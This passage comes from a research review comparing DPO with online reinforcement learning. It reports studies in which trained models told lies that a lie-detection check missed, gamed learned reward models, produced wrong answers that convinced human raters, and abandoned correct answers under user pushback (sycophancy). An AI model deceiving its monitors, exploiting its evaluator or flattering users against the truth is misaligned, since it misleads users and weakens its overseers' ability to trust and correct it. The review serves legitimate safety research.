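But DPO's loss doesn't train a model to copy that average. At a detection rate of 70%, a model that treated all lies alike and was trained to the optimum would have an implicit reward gap of about 0.83 in favour of the truth. At β = 0.1, this gap would cut the odds of lying by a factor of about 4,000, so lies would almost vanish. The DPO models lied much more than that, which suggests that training stopped far from the optimum or that what the models learned from the dataset's answers generalized poorly to their own.

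Before this training, the Llama model already gave deceptive answers to 22% of the test prompts, often where the background facts described an assistant under pressure to lie or where the lie was harmless. A rate below 25% after DPO may therefore mean mainly that training changed the model very little. That is still a safer outcome than GRPO's, but it is weaker evidence that DPO teaches honesty from bad labels.

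Strong regularization also made models trained with GRPO honest. With a check that caught about 68% of lies, the share of deceptive answers fell towards zero as Cundy and Gleave raised the regularization coefficient β. When they lowered β below 0.05, about 90% of answers were lies that the check missed, and the text became increasingly repetitive. β made much less difference with a check that caught about 91% of lies.

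They report less than 10% deception for DPO even at extremely low values of β, and they attribute this to its limited exploration. They ran that test only with a check that caught about 90% of lies, and GRPO's results with that check also depended little on β. It is still unclear whether DPO would keep deception low with weak regularization and a poor check. Judging by the averages, it might, because a lower β pushes a learner that has only the average further towards the truth.

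The other limits are those of a controlled experiment:

- All the results come from one dataset, and every pair in it sets a truthful answer against a lie. Ordinary preference data would often pair two truthful answers, or two answers that differ mainly in quality, and would give DPO a less consistent lesson in honesty.
- The labellers followed a fixed rule. They looked at nothing except whether an answer was true and whether the check had flagged it.
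- The largest trained model had 8 billion parameters. A larger model may learn more from each pair, and could then pick up exceptions that this one missed.
- Nobody measured how useful the answers were, so the experiment can't show what DPO's caution cost.

The pairs also came from other AI models. If developers sampled them from the model they were about to train, the examples would be closer to that model's own behaviour, including the kinds of lies it tells, and DPO's result might differ.

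### Follow-up work in 2026

Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the online half of the experiment with Llama models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They used a variant of GRPO and adjusted the penalty during each run to hold the KL divergence near 0.15. With a check that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34% for the smallest model to 14% for the largest.

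That result is encouraging for online training, because it could easily have gone the other way. When the check was weak, larger reward models were better at learning the cheap labeller's preference for undetected lies. But larger reference models lied less to begin with, and the KL constraint kept the trained models close to them. When Hollinsworth and colleagues estimated the two influences statistically, both mattered, and in twelve of fourteen sets of experiments the sizes of the two influences did not differ significantly. Keeping a model close to its reference therefore protects users only to the extent that the reference is honest.

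The check also has to be trained on suitable data. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it on a different dataset, the version that read the Qwen models' internal activity wrongly flagged more than 30% of the truthful answers in the preference data at a detection rate of 90%. Their main experiments included no DPO runs, so the evidence that DPO resists this kind of exploitation still comes from the original study.

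*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests imitation training, DPO and a short GRPO run on agents with an incentive to deceive customers. GRPO produced no statistically clear change after 50 steps. This is weak evidence about safety, because Cundy and Gleave's online runs lasted nearly 300 batches of 512 responses, and when a model trains on its own samples, exploitation can look negligible for some time before it grows quickly.

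### Good labels and a flawed reward model

In the experiments so far, the labels contained the error. Error can also arise when a reward model learns good labels imperfectly. Offline DPO can then avoid the flawed evaluator by training on the labels directly.

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) studied this case by treating a large existing reward model as the true judge, so that success could be measured exactly. The reward model scored responses that the starting models had written to 120,000 prompts. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the winner and a random one became the loser.

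Sun and colleagues used reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), which trains the model so that the gap between its implicit rewards for two responses matches the gap between the judge's scores, multiplied by a constant. If the judge gave the responses 5.5 and 5.3, the target would be 0.2 times that constant. DPO is the special case in which the target is infinite, so it keeps pushing the winner's implicit reward further above the loser's. Because the same loss works on fixed or fresh responses, Sun and colleagues could change the source of the responses and keep nearly everything else the same.

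The table shows the share of comparisons each trained model won against its starting model, according to the true judge. All the RPO runs used four responses per prompt and the same version of the loss.

| Training | Evaluator | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | true judge | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| Offline RPO | true judge | 70.2% | 77.1% |
| Online RPO | true judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |
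| Online RPO | reward model trained on the pairs | 57.3% | 52.9% |

Online training with direct access to the judge beat offline training with the same loss by eight or nine points. When a learned reward model replaced the judge, online training barely improved on the starting model. The reward model's scores kept rising during training while the true judge's scores fell, the usual sign of evaluator exploitation. Sun and colleagues also used the true judge to select checkpoints, which a developer with only a learned reward model could not do. Without that selection, the results in the bottom row could have been worse.

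A developer who has a fixed set of good labels and cannot get more from the judge has reason to prefer DPO. Sun and colleagues recommend offline training when humans supply the labels, and online training when a strong reward model or a program that checks outputs is available.

No offline run in their experiment used a flawed evaluator, though, so the experiment doesn't show that offline training resists one. To test that, they would have had to relabel the fixed pairs with the learned reward model, as developers often do, and train with DPO on the new labels.

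Sun and colleagues defined the judge's score as true quality, so no result of online training with the true judge could have counted as exploiting that judge. If people disagreed with the judge about some responses, online training's eight-point gain could include more exploitation of the judge's mistakes as well as better answers.

They also trained the 70-billion-parameter model for several rounds, updating the reference model each time and, for the offline version, generating and scoring new pairs. Both versions kept improving, and the gap between them narrowed. After three rounds, the online version won 93.8% of comparisons on a separate set of prompts. Because the true judge scored every round, these runs test how well repeated training produces responses a judge prefers, but they don't show what happens when the judge is flawed.

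### Online training with constraints

If online training does badly because it produces responses that the reward model can't score accurately, one remedy is to keep it from producing them. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) first tested whether reward models do fail on such responses. They sorted responses from three PPO runs by whether every token could plausibly have appeared in the reward model's training data. When every token passed this test, the reward model agreed with a larger "gold" model, which stood in for the truth, in 72–76% of comparisons. For the other responses, it agreed in only 58–62%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Those responses also became more common as training went on.

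Their method, behaviour-supported policy optimization (BSPO), adds a second output to the reward model that predicts the next token in the reward model's training data. When the language model chooses a token that this output gives a probability below one in 10,000, the algorithm replaces the estimated value of continuing from there with a very low number. Training then avoids such tokens, however highly the reward model would have scored the finished response. This gives online training the pessimism about unfamiliar actions that protected Li and colleagues' simulated robots and that DPO lacks.

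Dai and colleagues then compared the trained models directly. DPO beat PPO in 62% of comparisons but beat BSPO in only 26%. On this evidence, offline training is better than unrestrained online training and much worse than online training with a suitable constraint. However, the PPO model was a weak baseline because it had no KL penalty, which most developers would include. Dai and colleagues also trained a version of PPO with a KL penalty but did not compare DPO with it. DPO learned directly from preference pairs, so once again only the online methods used the flawed reward model.

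A larger set of constraints appears in work by Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They start from the sign of the advantage, which decides whether an update makes a response more or less probable. An error in the reward model does the most obvious damage when it flips that sign and makes training reinforce a bad response. For each response, their method, SignCert-PO, calculates the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would flip the sign. If that change has size Δ, the response's advantage gets the weight

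1 − ε/Δ

where ε sets how much error the method allows for. With ε = 1, a response with Δ = 4 keeps 75% of its influence and one with Δ = 1 has none. A response with Δ = 0.5 gets a weight of −1, so the update moves in the opposite direction from the one that the reward model recommended.

Ono and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. A gold reward model labelled the original pairs, and a smaller reward model trained on those pairs guided the online runs. The gold model then compared the finished models' summaries with summaries written by people:

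| Method | How it treats the reward model's errors | Final win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | no preference training | 15.7% |
| UWO | lowers scores on which several reward models disagree | 6.1% |
| Dr.GRPO | KL penalty only | 21.0% |
| BSPO | penalizes tokens unfamiliar to the reward model | 40.4% |
| AdvPO | uses pessimistic estimates of the scores | 47.0% |
| DPO | trains offline, without the reward model | 49.2% |
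| SignCert-PO | reduces or reverses updates that small errors could flip | 60.0% |

Dr.GRPO, an online method closely related to GRPO, scores very poorly in this table, but it peaked at 55.8% during training, above DPO's peak of 52.3%, before declining. A developer who knew when to stop training would have got a better model from the online run, while one who relied on the reward model's rising score would have done much better with DPO, which lost only about three points from its peak.

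The table also weakens the case that constraints in general make online training the better choice. Three of the four constrained methods finished below DPO, including BSPO, which had easily beaten DPO in Dai and colleagues' experiments. UWO did worse than using only the KL penalty, perhaps because several reward models can share the same mistake. Ono and colleagues also tuned every method in their main comparison by its win rate as judged by the gold model, so a developer without a trustworthy judge might choose worse settings for any of them.

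The summarization task with the smallest model was also an unusually difficult setting for online training. On the same task with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, Dr.GRPO raised the win rate from 35.6% to 89.9%, while BSPO reached only 63.1%. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general requests, Dr.GRPO made both of the Qwen models tested worse. The danger from a learned reward model clearly varies with the model and the task, so a comparison with DPO in one setting can't show how large that danger usually is.

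None of these constraints replaces the KL penalty. When Ono and colleagues cut the penalty's coefficient β to 0.001, quality collapsed under both Dr.GRPO and SignCert-PO. At both 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO did better than Dr.GRPO.

### Wrong answers that convince human raters

The experiments above use simulated labellers or AI judges, but people who worry about online training often cite a study with human raters. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. Their models answered questions about long passages and wrote programs. Raters had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

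Training raised the raters' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly made the models' work more correct. On the reading questions, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41% to 65% with a reward model made for the task, and from 47% to 70% with one based on general human preferences. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The raters spent as much time as before, or slightly more, so carelessness doesn't explain the change.

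In a control run, Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead. The models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Online training therefore made wrong answers persuasive only when the reward shared the weaknesses of human judgment.

This is strong evidence that online training can exploit human raters. It doesn't show that offline training would exploit them less, because Wen and colleagues trained every model on these rewards with PPO, an online method. A DPO model could have learned persuasive mistakes from the same kind of data, just as DPO can learn to flatter users from pairs in which the flattering response is preferred.

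The arithmetic of the honesty check doesn't settle what would have happened either, because DPO stayed mostly honest there with labels that favoured true answers by a wide margin. In the reading task, raters misjudged 41–43% of the starting models' answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If the labels on a fixed dataset were that unreliable, they would favour correct answers only slightly on average, and could favour a persuasive style more consistently than correctness. Many of the starting models' wrong answers already fooled people, so even a modest dataset would contain plenty of them. To find out, someone would have to collect pairs of answers from the starting models, label them with the same rewards, train a DPO model on them and show its mistakes to the same kind of raters.

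## Faults that offline training learns from its data

Offline training can give a model a bad trait even if no evaluator overrated that trait. The best-documented example is OLMo 3, an open language model from the research institute Ai2. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that the model's DPO stage more than doubled how often it abandoned a correct answer because a user objected, although the training pairs contain almost nothing resembling this behaviour. This bears on the last premise of the safety argument, that offline training doesn't cause equally bad behaviour by some route other than search.

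### The two writers behind OLMo 3's preference data

Blank and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then objected to each answer with messages such as "Are you sure?" or "Most people agree that's the wrong answer". A few of the 11 objections appealed to an expert, a textbook or research, but none named another option. The model showed sycophantic agreement, meaning it switched to a wrong answer, in 12.5% of cases after it had learned to imitate example answers and 31.6% after DPO. The rate was 33.0% after a final stage of online training with a checking program, so that stage neither caused nor repaired the fault.

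In about half of the DPO pairs, which follow the recipe Lambert described, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. No evaluator compared the two, because the recipe treats the larger model's response as the better one. For nearly all the other pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected responses from those written by a pool of 23 models.

When Blank and colleagues trained only on the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged, sycophantic agreement rose to 21%. Training only on the Qwen pairs raised it to 38% (35% in their main text). Qwen3-32B gives way to 13.6% of objections and Qwen3-0.6B to 0.6%, so the model trained on the Qwen pairs became nearly three times as sycophantic as the worse of its two teachers.

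When the labels were reversed so that the small model's responses were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. But accuracy on the full set of questions also dropped, from 58% to 39%, so reversing the labels is not a remedy. Much of that drop came from wordy answers that exceeded the length limit before naming an option.

Blank and colleagues then had nine models from three families rewrite the responses, and trained 15 more versions of OLMo 3 on different pairs of writers. A selection of the results, with each writer's own rate of sycophantic agreement in brackets, shows that the trained model depends on the contrast between the writers much more than on how sycophantic the winning writer is:

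| Writer of chosen responses | Writer of rejected responses | Rate after DPO (12.5% before) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |
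| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |

Training OLMo 3 to prefer Qwen3-14B's responses to Qwen3-0.6B's nearly tripled how often it gave in, even though Qwen3-14B gives in less often than OLMo 3 did before DPO. OLMo-2-32B gives in twice as often as OLMo 3 did before DPO, but training OLMo 3 to prefer its responses to those of an even more sycophantic model barely changed OLMo 3's rate. Across all the pairs, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the trained models' rates (R² = 0.76).

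The two runs with Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B don't fit this account. The 14-billion-parameter model is slightly less sycophantic than the smaller one, so preferring its responses should have lowered the rate of sycophantic agreement, but the rate doubled. The models' relative size predicts the direction of the change about as well as their relative sycophancy does. Sycophantic agreement rose in nine of the ten runs in which the larger model wrote the chosen responses and fell in five of the six in which the smaller one did. Both exceptions come from the OLMo 2 family, where the smaller model is more sycophantic. Another difference between strong and weak models may therefore explain part of the effect. If so, matching the two models for sycophancy, as Blank and colleagues recommend, might not be enough.

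### How a contrast amplifies a trait

The DPO loss explains why a trained model can overshoot both of its teachers. Suppose that model C writes every chosen response and model R every rejected one, and that someone is shown two responses, y₁ and y₂, one from each model. The chance that y₁ is the chosen one is

p_C(y₁)·p_R(y₂) / [p_C(y₁)·p_R(y₂) + p_C(y₂)·p_R(y₁)] = σ(log[p_C(y₁)/p_R(y₁)] − log[p_C(y₂)/p_R(y₂)])

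This is the Bradley-Terry model, with log[p_C(y)/p_R(y)] as the score of a response. With enough data, the implicit reward would approach that score, which measures how much more likely C is than R to write the response. The score reflects quality only where the two writers differ in quality.

The trained model's probabilities then become proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · (p_C(y|x)/p_R(y|x))^(1/β)

so training multiplies the habits of the reference model by the contrast between the writers. If C gives way in 13.6% of cases and R in 0.6%, the contrast multiplies the odds of giving way by about 26 at β = 1. A reference model that starts at 12.5% would end at 79%, far above either writer.

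The formula covers only the kinds of prompt that the data include, and the OLMo 3 data include almost no users disputing an answer. The model must have generalized from differences between the writers on ordinary requests, and the formula can't say how. It does predict that the rejected responses matter, which Blank and colleagues tested on the full OLMo 3 dataset. When they fine-tuned the model to imitate only the chosen responses, sycophantic agreement rose to 21%, less than half the increase under DPO. Six other objectives that contrast good responses with bad ones, including KTO, IPO and SimPO, took it to between 32% and 45%. (The highest figure comes from a run that damaged the model so badly that nearly half its replies to objections contained no readable answer.)

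A reward model fitted to the same pairs would learn the same contrast, so online training that relied on it could develop the same fault. Blank and colleagues didn't compare the two, so their results show that offline training can do this damage, but not that online training from the same labels would do less.

### Tülu 3, where DPO reduced sycophancy

DPO doesn't always have this effect. In the official versions of Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model from an earlier open project, sycophantic agreement fell from 11.4% to 7.0% at the DPO stage and to 5.3% after online training. Tülu 3's preference data contained responses from a varied pool of models, including the model in training, and a GPT judge picked the winning responses.

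When Blank and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts but had the two Qwen models write the responses, DPO raised the rate to 27%. With the same starting model and prompts, changing the source of the responses turned a small improvement into a large deterioration. The fault is therefore avoidable in principle, but nobody can judge the safety of an offline run from its algorithm alone.

DPO also caused this increase only for milder objections, which didn't name a particular wrong answer. When the user's objection did name one, OLMo 3 already adopted wrong answers 97.5% of the time before DPO, and did so 96.7% of the time afterwards.

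### Traits that pass through labels alone

A model can pick up a trait from preference labels even if it wrote all the training responses itself. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral model wrote sequences of numbers, and a copy of that model, instructed to love a certain animal, served as the judge. For each prompt, the winner was the sequence whose probability rose most under that instruction, and the loser was the one whose probability rose least. DPO on these pairs made the neutral model more likely to name the judge's animal as its favourite, and swapping the labels made it less likely to. The effect was clear for cats and lions and weak for pandas.

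The setting favours transfer because the pairs came from exact probabilities rather than a judge's written verdicts, and because the two models were copies of each other. When Anthropic first studied this effect, called subliminal learning, it found that a trait did not reliably pass between models built on different base models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) has since found transfer across different starting weights, training data and architectures, so using an unrelated model as a writer or judge does not rule it out.

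Models can also inherit faults during online training. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge with a planted preference for an animal scored a small model's answers during reinforcement learning, and the small model picked up the preference through the scores. Fixed data add a second source of faults, the other models that wrote the responses. Online training avoids this source because the current model writes every response.

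### When labels that favour agreement make sycophancy grow

The labels in the OLMo 3 data show no preference for agreement, but labels from human raters often do favor it, because people tend to like responses that share their views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training with such labels makes a model more sycophantic.

Take a prompt in which the user states something false. Let A be 1 for a response that endorses the claim and 0 for one that doesn't. By the formula for the optimum π*, the rate of agreement there is E[A · exp(r/β)]/Z, where E is an average over the reference model's responses and Z is E[exp(r/β)]. The reference model's own rate, E[A], equals E[A] · E[exp(r/β)]/Z. Subtracting one from the other gives

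change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z

with the covariance taken over the reference model's responses. Sycophancy grows exactly when agreement goes together with a high exponentiated reward. If the reference model agrees with the false claim in a share p of its responses, the change can also be written as

p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among agreeing responses and m₀ the average among the others. The factor p(1 − p) vanishes when the reference model never agrees with the claim, so training has nothing to amplify.

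With a large β, exp(r/β) is almost linear in r, and the condition reduces to whether agreeing responses score higher on average. With a small β, a few very high scores can outweigh many low ones. Suppose 20% of responses agree with the claim and the rest correct it. Every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing responses, 90% score 0 and 10% are so well put that they score 2. Agreeing responses average only 0.2, and at β = 1 training reduces them from 20% to 13% of all responses. At β = 0.1, training raises them to 99.8%. Their share grows whenever β is below about 0.46. A developer who checked only that the reward model scores corrections higher on average would miss this increase. The average verdict on lies in Cundy and Gleave's experiment similarly hid the high scores of lies that passed the check.

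Shapira and colleagues trace the average gap in reward to the labels. Only comparisons between an endorsement and a correction can produce the gap, and it depends on the average log-odds that the endorsement wins. Raters can therefore favour endorsement in most comparisons and still teach a preference for correction. If endorsements win 55% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten and 5% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds is −0.11, which slightly favours correction.

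To see how common the problem is, they took factual questions, added a user's wrong belief to each, and prompted a model to write 64 responses that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Then, without any training, they sampled several ordinary responses to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Taking more samples increased sycophancy on the prompts where endorsements scored higher and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

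The theorem describes only the optimum, not how training reaches it, so it applies to any method that comes close, and Shapira and colleagues mention PPO as one. DPO has the same optimum when its data are plentiful and cover every response, and biased labels would then make it as sycophantic as online training. Real offline runs fall short of that optimum, and the theorem doesn't show which method gets closer on a given dataset. Besides biased raters, a contrast between two writers can create an implicit reward correlated with giving way to the user, which is the better explanation for OLMo 3.

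### Sycophancy from earlier stages of training

Sycophancy also has sources other than preference training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 model versions from five lineages, ranging from base models trained only to predict text to finished assistants. They found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins.

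One such fault is deference to a claim included in the question, such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model showed it. Yao and colleagues measured it by how much the suggestion reduced the lead in log-probability that the model's own answer had over the suggested one. Base models already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger with a record of mistakes. Across ten such comparisons on four sets of questions, finished models ranked the sources in the same order as their base models in 196 of 200 cases.

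Later training made the lead of models' first answers over the alternatives 2 to 20 times as large. Finished models therefore changed their answers less often, even where a suggestion shifted their probabilities just as much. In those cases, a test that counts only changed answers would make finished models look more resistant to influence than they are. The larger lead also makes a model harder to correct when it is wrong.

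The other kind is giving up an answer when the user objects in a later message, which is close to what Blank and colleagues measured. Base models mostly kept their answers after "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", while every later version of each model gave them up more often. The behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples. In Tülu 3, the version from that stage gave up its answers most often and DPO lowered the rate, which agrees with Blank and colleagues' finding. In OLMo 2, the rate rose at every stage.

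OLMo 2 had the fault even though 20 different models wrote its preference data, so using a varied pool of writers may not prevent it. The fault can also enter before any preference pair is used, as it did in OLMo 2. *Value Drifts*, a study of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, found that supervised fine-tuning largely sets a model's values and that preference training rarely changes them afterwards. An offline method that changes its reference model very little will keep whatever faults that model already has.

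The distinction between these faults and evaluator exploitation matters less to the safety claim than it may seem. Someone who talks a model out of a correct answer is left with a wrong one, whether training found the habit of giving way by search or copied it from the data. The OLMo 3 case shows that the argument's last premise is not true in general. Inherited faults may still usually be milder, because the writers of the data already had the habit of giving way to objections, whereas a search can find behaviour that earlier models showed too rarely for anyone to notice.

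### How far inspecting the data helps

Developers can examine every pair in a fixed dataset before training. This is an advantage over online training, where most responses don't exist until the run is under way. OLMo 3 is a good test of how much this helps, because Ai2 published the model's whole preference dataset, Dolci.

Reading the pairs would have been falsely reassuring. Only 4% of them contain more than one exchange between user and model, and Blank and colleagues found just 11 in which the user corrects a fact, none of them an example of sycophancy. They also had an AI judge look for agreement with the user's opinions in all 260,000 pairs. The judge found it in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. Where exactly one response endorsed a false belief, that response was chosen only 10.6% of the time, so the dataset appears to teach models to correct their users.

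Automated filtering did no better. Blank and colleagues measured the difference between each pair's two responses in the model's internal activity, then scored the pair by how closely that difference resembled the change DPO had caused. Removing the 60,000 highest-scoring pairs did not reduce sycophancy. A random 75,000 of the Qwen pairs reproduced nearly the full effect, while 10,000 raised the rate only from 12.5% to 14.3%. Each pair seems to carry a little of the signal, so a developer would have to discard most of the dataset to remove it.

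The same technique had worked well on a different fault in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a 2026 study by the interpretability company Goodfire. After DPO, OLMo 2 began to comply with harmful requests when they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Removing 30,000 of the 378,000 preference pairs cut this behaviour by 63%, and swapping the labels on those pairs cut it by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics. Leaving out the four worst of the 20 writers cut it by 84%. The technique succeeded because, in the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response plainly complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

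This method is also of limited use for checking a dataset before training. To compute the direction to search for, Goodfire needed responses from a model that had already gone through DPO. Developers can use the method to repair a dataset after one bad run, but only if they notice the fault.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, also from 2026, comes closer to true inspection. The method passes the dataset through the model before DPO, looks for concepts that separate chosen from rejected responses, and predicts which behaviours training will strengthen. The predictions matched what the model learned with an R² of 0.9. On Dolci, Goodfire found pairs that reward dangerous answers inside fictional stories, and a tendency to invent web links. Ai2 (2026) says Goodfire could trace part of the loss of safety to individual examples because the data was open.

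Sycophancy again proved harder. Goodfire expected DPO on Dolci to increase it, but its general tests came out about neutral. Its analysis did find that the trained model praised users for nonsensical ideas about physics, a habit Goodfire could not fully remove. Goodfire doesn't describe the fault that Blank and colleagues found with the same dataset, a readiness to abandon correct answers. The two groups used different tests and partly different models, so their results don't contradict each other, but a serious fault can evidently go unnoticed even when the overall prediction score is good.

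Changing the training signal may work better than deleting data. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, the paper behind Goodfire's method, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) planted traits such as overconfidence and conflict avoidance in 5% of the training prompts and tried four ways to suppress them. Filtering out individual tokens was less reliable for broad traits than the other three. One of those subtracts a measure of the trait from the reward. Another adds an instruction during training that asks for the trait, so that the model links the trait to the instruction instead of learning it as a general habit. Both require the developer to know which trait to suppress.

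Some methods look for a hidden trait without being told what it is. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, showed how to select ordinary-looking preference pairs that together make a model act as if it had a secret instruction. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) then used DPO data selected this way to recover prompts describing the hidden trait. However, selection had concentrated the trait in those pairs. When Blank and colleagues used the same selection method on the Qwen pairs in Dolci, the 25,000 pairs that scored highest for sycophancy raised it by less than three percentage points more than a random 25,000.

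Testing the models that wrote the data would have been more informative than reading the data. Before collecting any, a developer could have put the same objections to Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B and seen that one gives in to them more than 20 times as often as the other. This check takes little effort and needs no access to a model's internal activity, but it covers only faults someone thinks to test for, and the results for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B show that it can get even the direction wrong.

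## How offline methods overoptimize without querying an evaluator

Offline training can make a model worse while its loss keeps improving, even if the evaluator made no systematic mistakes and the writers had no bad habits to pass on. The main measurements of this are from 2024 and cover small models (770 million to 6.9 billion parameters). These models got worse in much the same way as models trained online against a flawed reward model, although no evaluator scored their responses during training.

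### Measurements of the decline

The usual yardstick comes from online training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated a "gold" reward model as the truth, trained language models against imperfect copies of it, and followed the gold score as the language models moved away from their starting point. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score roughly follows the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

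Here α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data, and β is a fitted constant unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. The score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. If α is twice β, for example, the score peaks at a KL divergence of about 7.4 and is back to its starting value at about 55.

*Direct Preference Optimization* had left open whether DPO declines in this way. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that it does. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of the KL coefficient. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL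 divergence grew. When the KL constraint was loose, most runs of the largest model did best after about a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. Repetition can't explain the decline, because preference training had not yet used any pair twice.

The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference model and began to decline almost immediately. The largest model trained with IPO declined little or not at all, perhaps because of the target in IPO's loss.

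Gao's curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted them about as well as Gao's curve. The fit therefore shows little more than that both the offline and online curves rise and then fall, which is weak evidence of a common cause.

The more worrying result for a developer is that the training statistics could not be used to detect the decline. For a model of a given size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly predicted the win rate well, so detecting the decline required testing the model's own summaries.

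Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared offline and online training directly in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They relabelled four public datasets with an 11-billion-parameter preference model, whose judgments they treated as ground truth. The offline runs applied the IPO loss to the relabelled pairs. The online runs applied the same loss to newly generated responses, ranked by a 770-million-parameter preference model trained on those pairs.

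In Tang and colleagues' experiments, both online and offline training improved the model at first and then made it worse. At the same KL divergence, online training generally did better on all four datasets. It also reached a higher peak, by a wide margin on summarization and helpfulness and a smaller one on the other two. If anything, the comparison favoured offline training, because it pooled offline runs with many settings but used a single setting for online training.

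The online model also reached the higher peak in Ono and colleagues' experiment, though their results look hard to reconcile with these. Their online model then lost about 35 points from its peak, while their DPO model lost three. Where offline training has an advantage, it is that performance declines more gently after the peak, which matters most to developers who can't tell when to stop training.

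### Why probability can move to responses nobody rated

Zeng and colleagues' three-response example showed that the DPO loss allows probability to move to a response outside the data. In Rafailov and colleagues' version, one rater preferred the first response to the second, another preferred the second to the first, and nobody rated the third.

Suppose the reference model gives the first two responses 49% each and the third 2%. If g is the gap between the implicit rewards of the first two, the total DPO loss is

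−log σ(g) − log σ(−g)

This is smallest at g = 0, where the trained model gives the first two responses equal probability. The distributions (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and (0.001, 0.001, 0.998) all meet that condition, so they have exactly the same loss. The same is true in the limit of (0, 0, 1), where the model always gives the response that nobody rated.

The online objective does distinguish between them. Moving from the reference model to (0, 0, 1) produces a KL divergence of log 50, or 3.9, which is a penalty of 0.39 points at a KL coefficient of 0.1. Online training would make that move only if the evaluator overrated the third response by enough to offset the penalty.

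However, the DPO loss does not itself push the model towards the third response. At the start of training, the effects of the two labels cancel out, and the model could remain unchanged. In a real network, the push comes from shared parameters, because an update that lowers the probability of a rejected response also changes the probabilities of many others.

Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on a toy task in which it chose one of three actions at each step. The network first learned to imitate a winning sequence, then trained on a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair and made the sequences in the pair less likely.

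Real datasets constrain the model even less, because they contain ratings for only a tiny fraction of the possible responses. Rafailov and colleagues prove that when the data underdetermine the model in this way, infinitely many models minimize the loss while assigning probability to unrated responses.

A fall in the probability of rated responses isn't always a bad sign. In the summarization runs, the preferred responses became less likely while the win rate was still rising. Song and colleagues explain that this can be desirable when a dataset contains only mediocre responses, because a good model then has to lower the probability of both responses in a pair and move towards better ones outside the dataset. Whether it finds better ones depends on how the network generalizes from the differences between responses in the training pairs.

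### Length as a case of bad generalization

When that generalization goes wrong, the best-documented result is excessive length. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on two sets of human preferences. In a dialogue dataset from Anthropic, the preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In a set of Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The preferred answers were only 5–8% longer, but DPO produced models whose answers were about twice as long as those in the data. A lower KL coefficient made them even longer.

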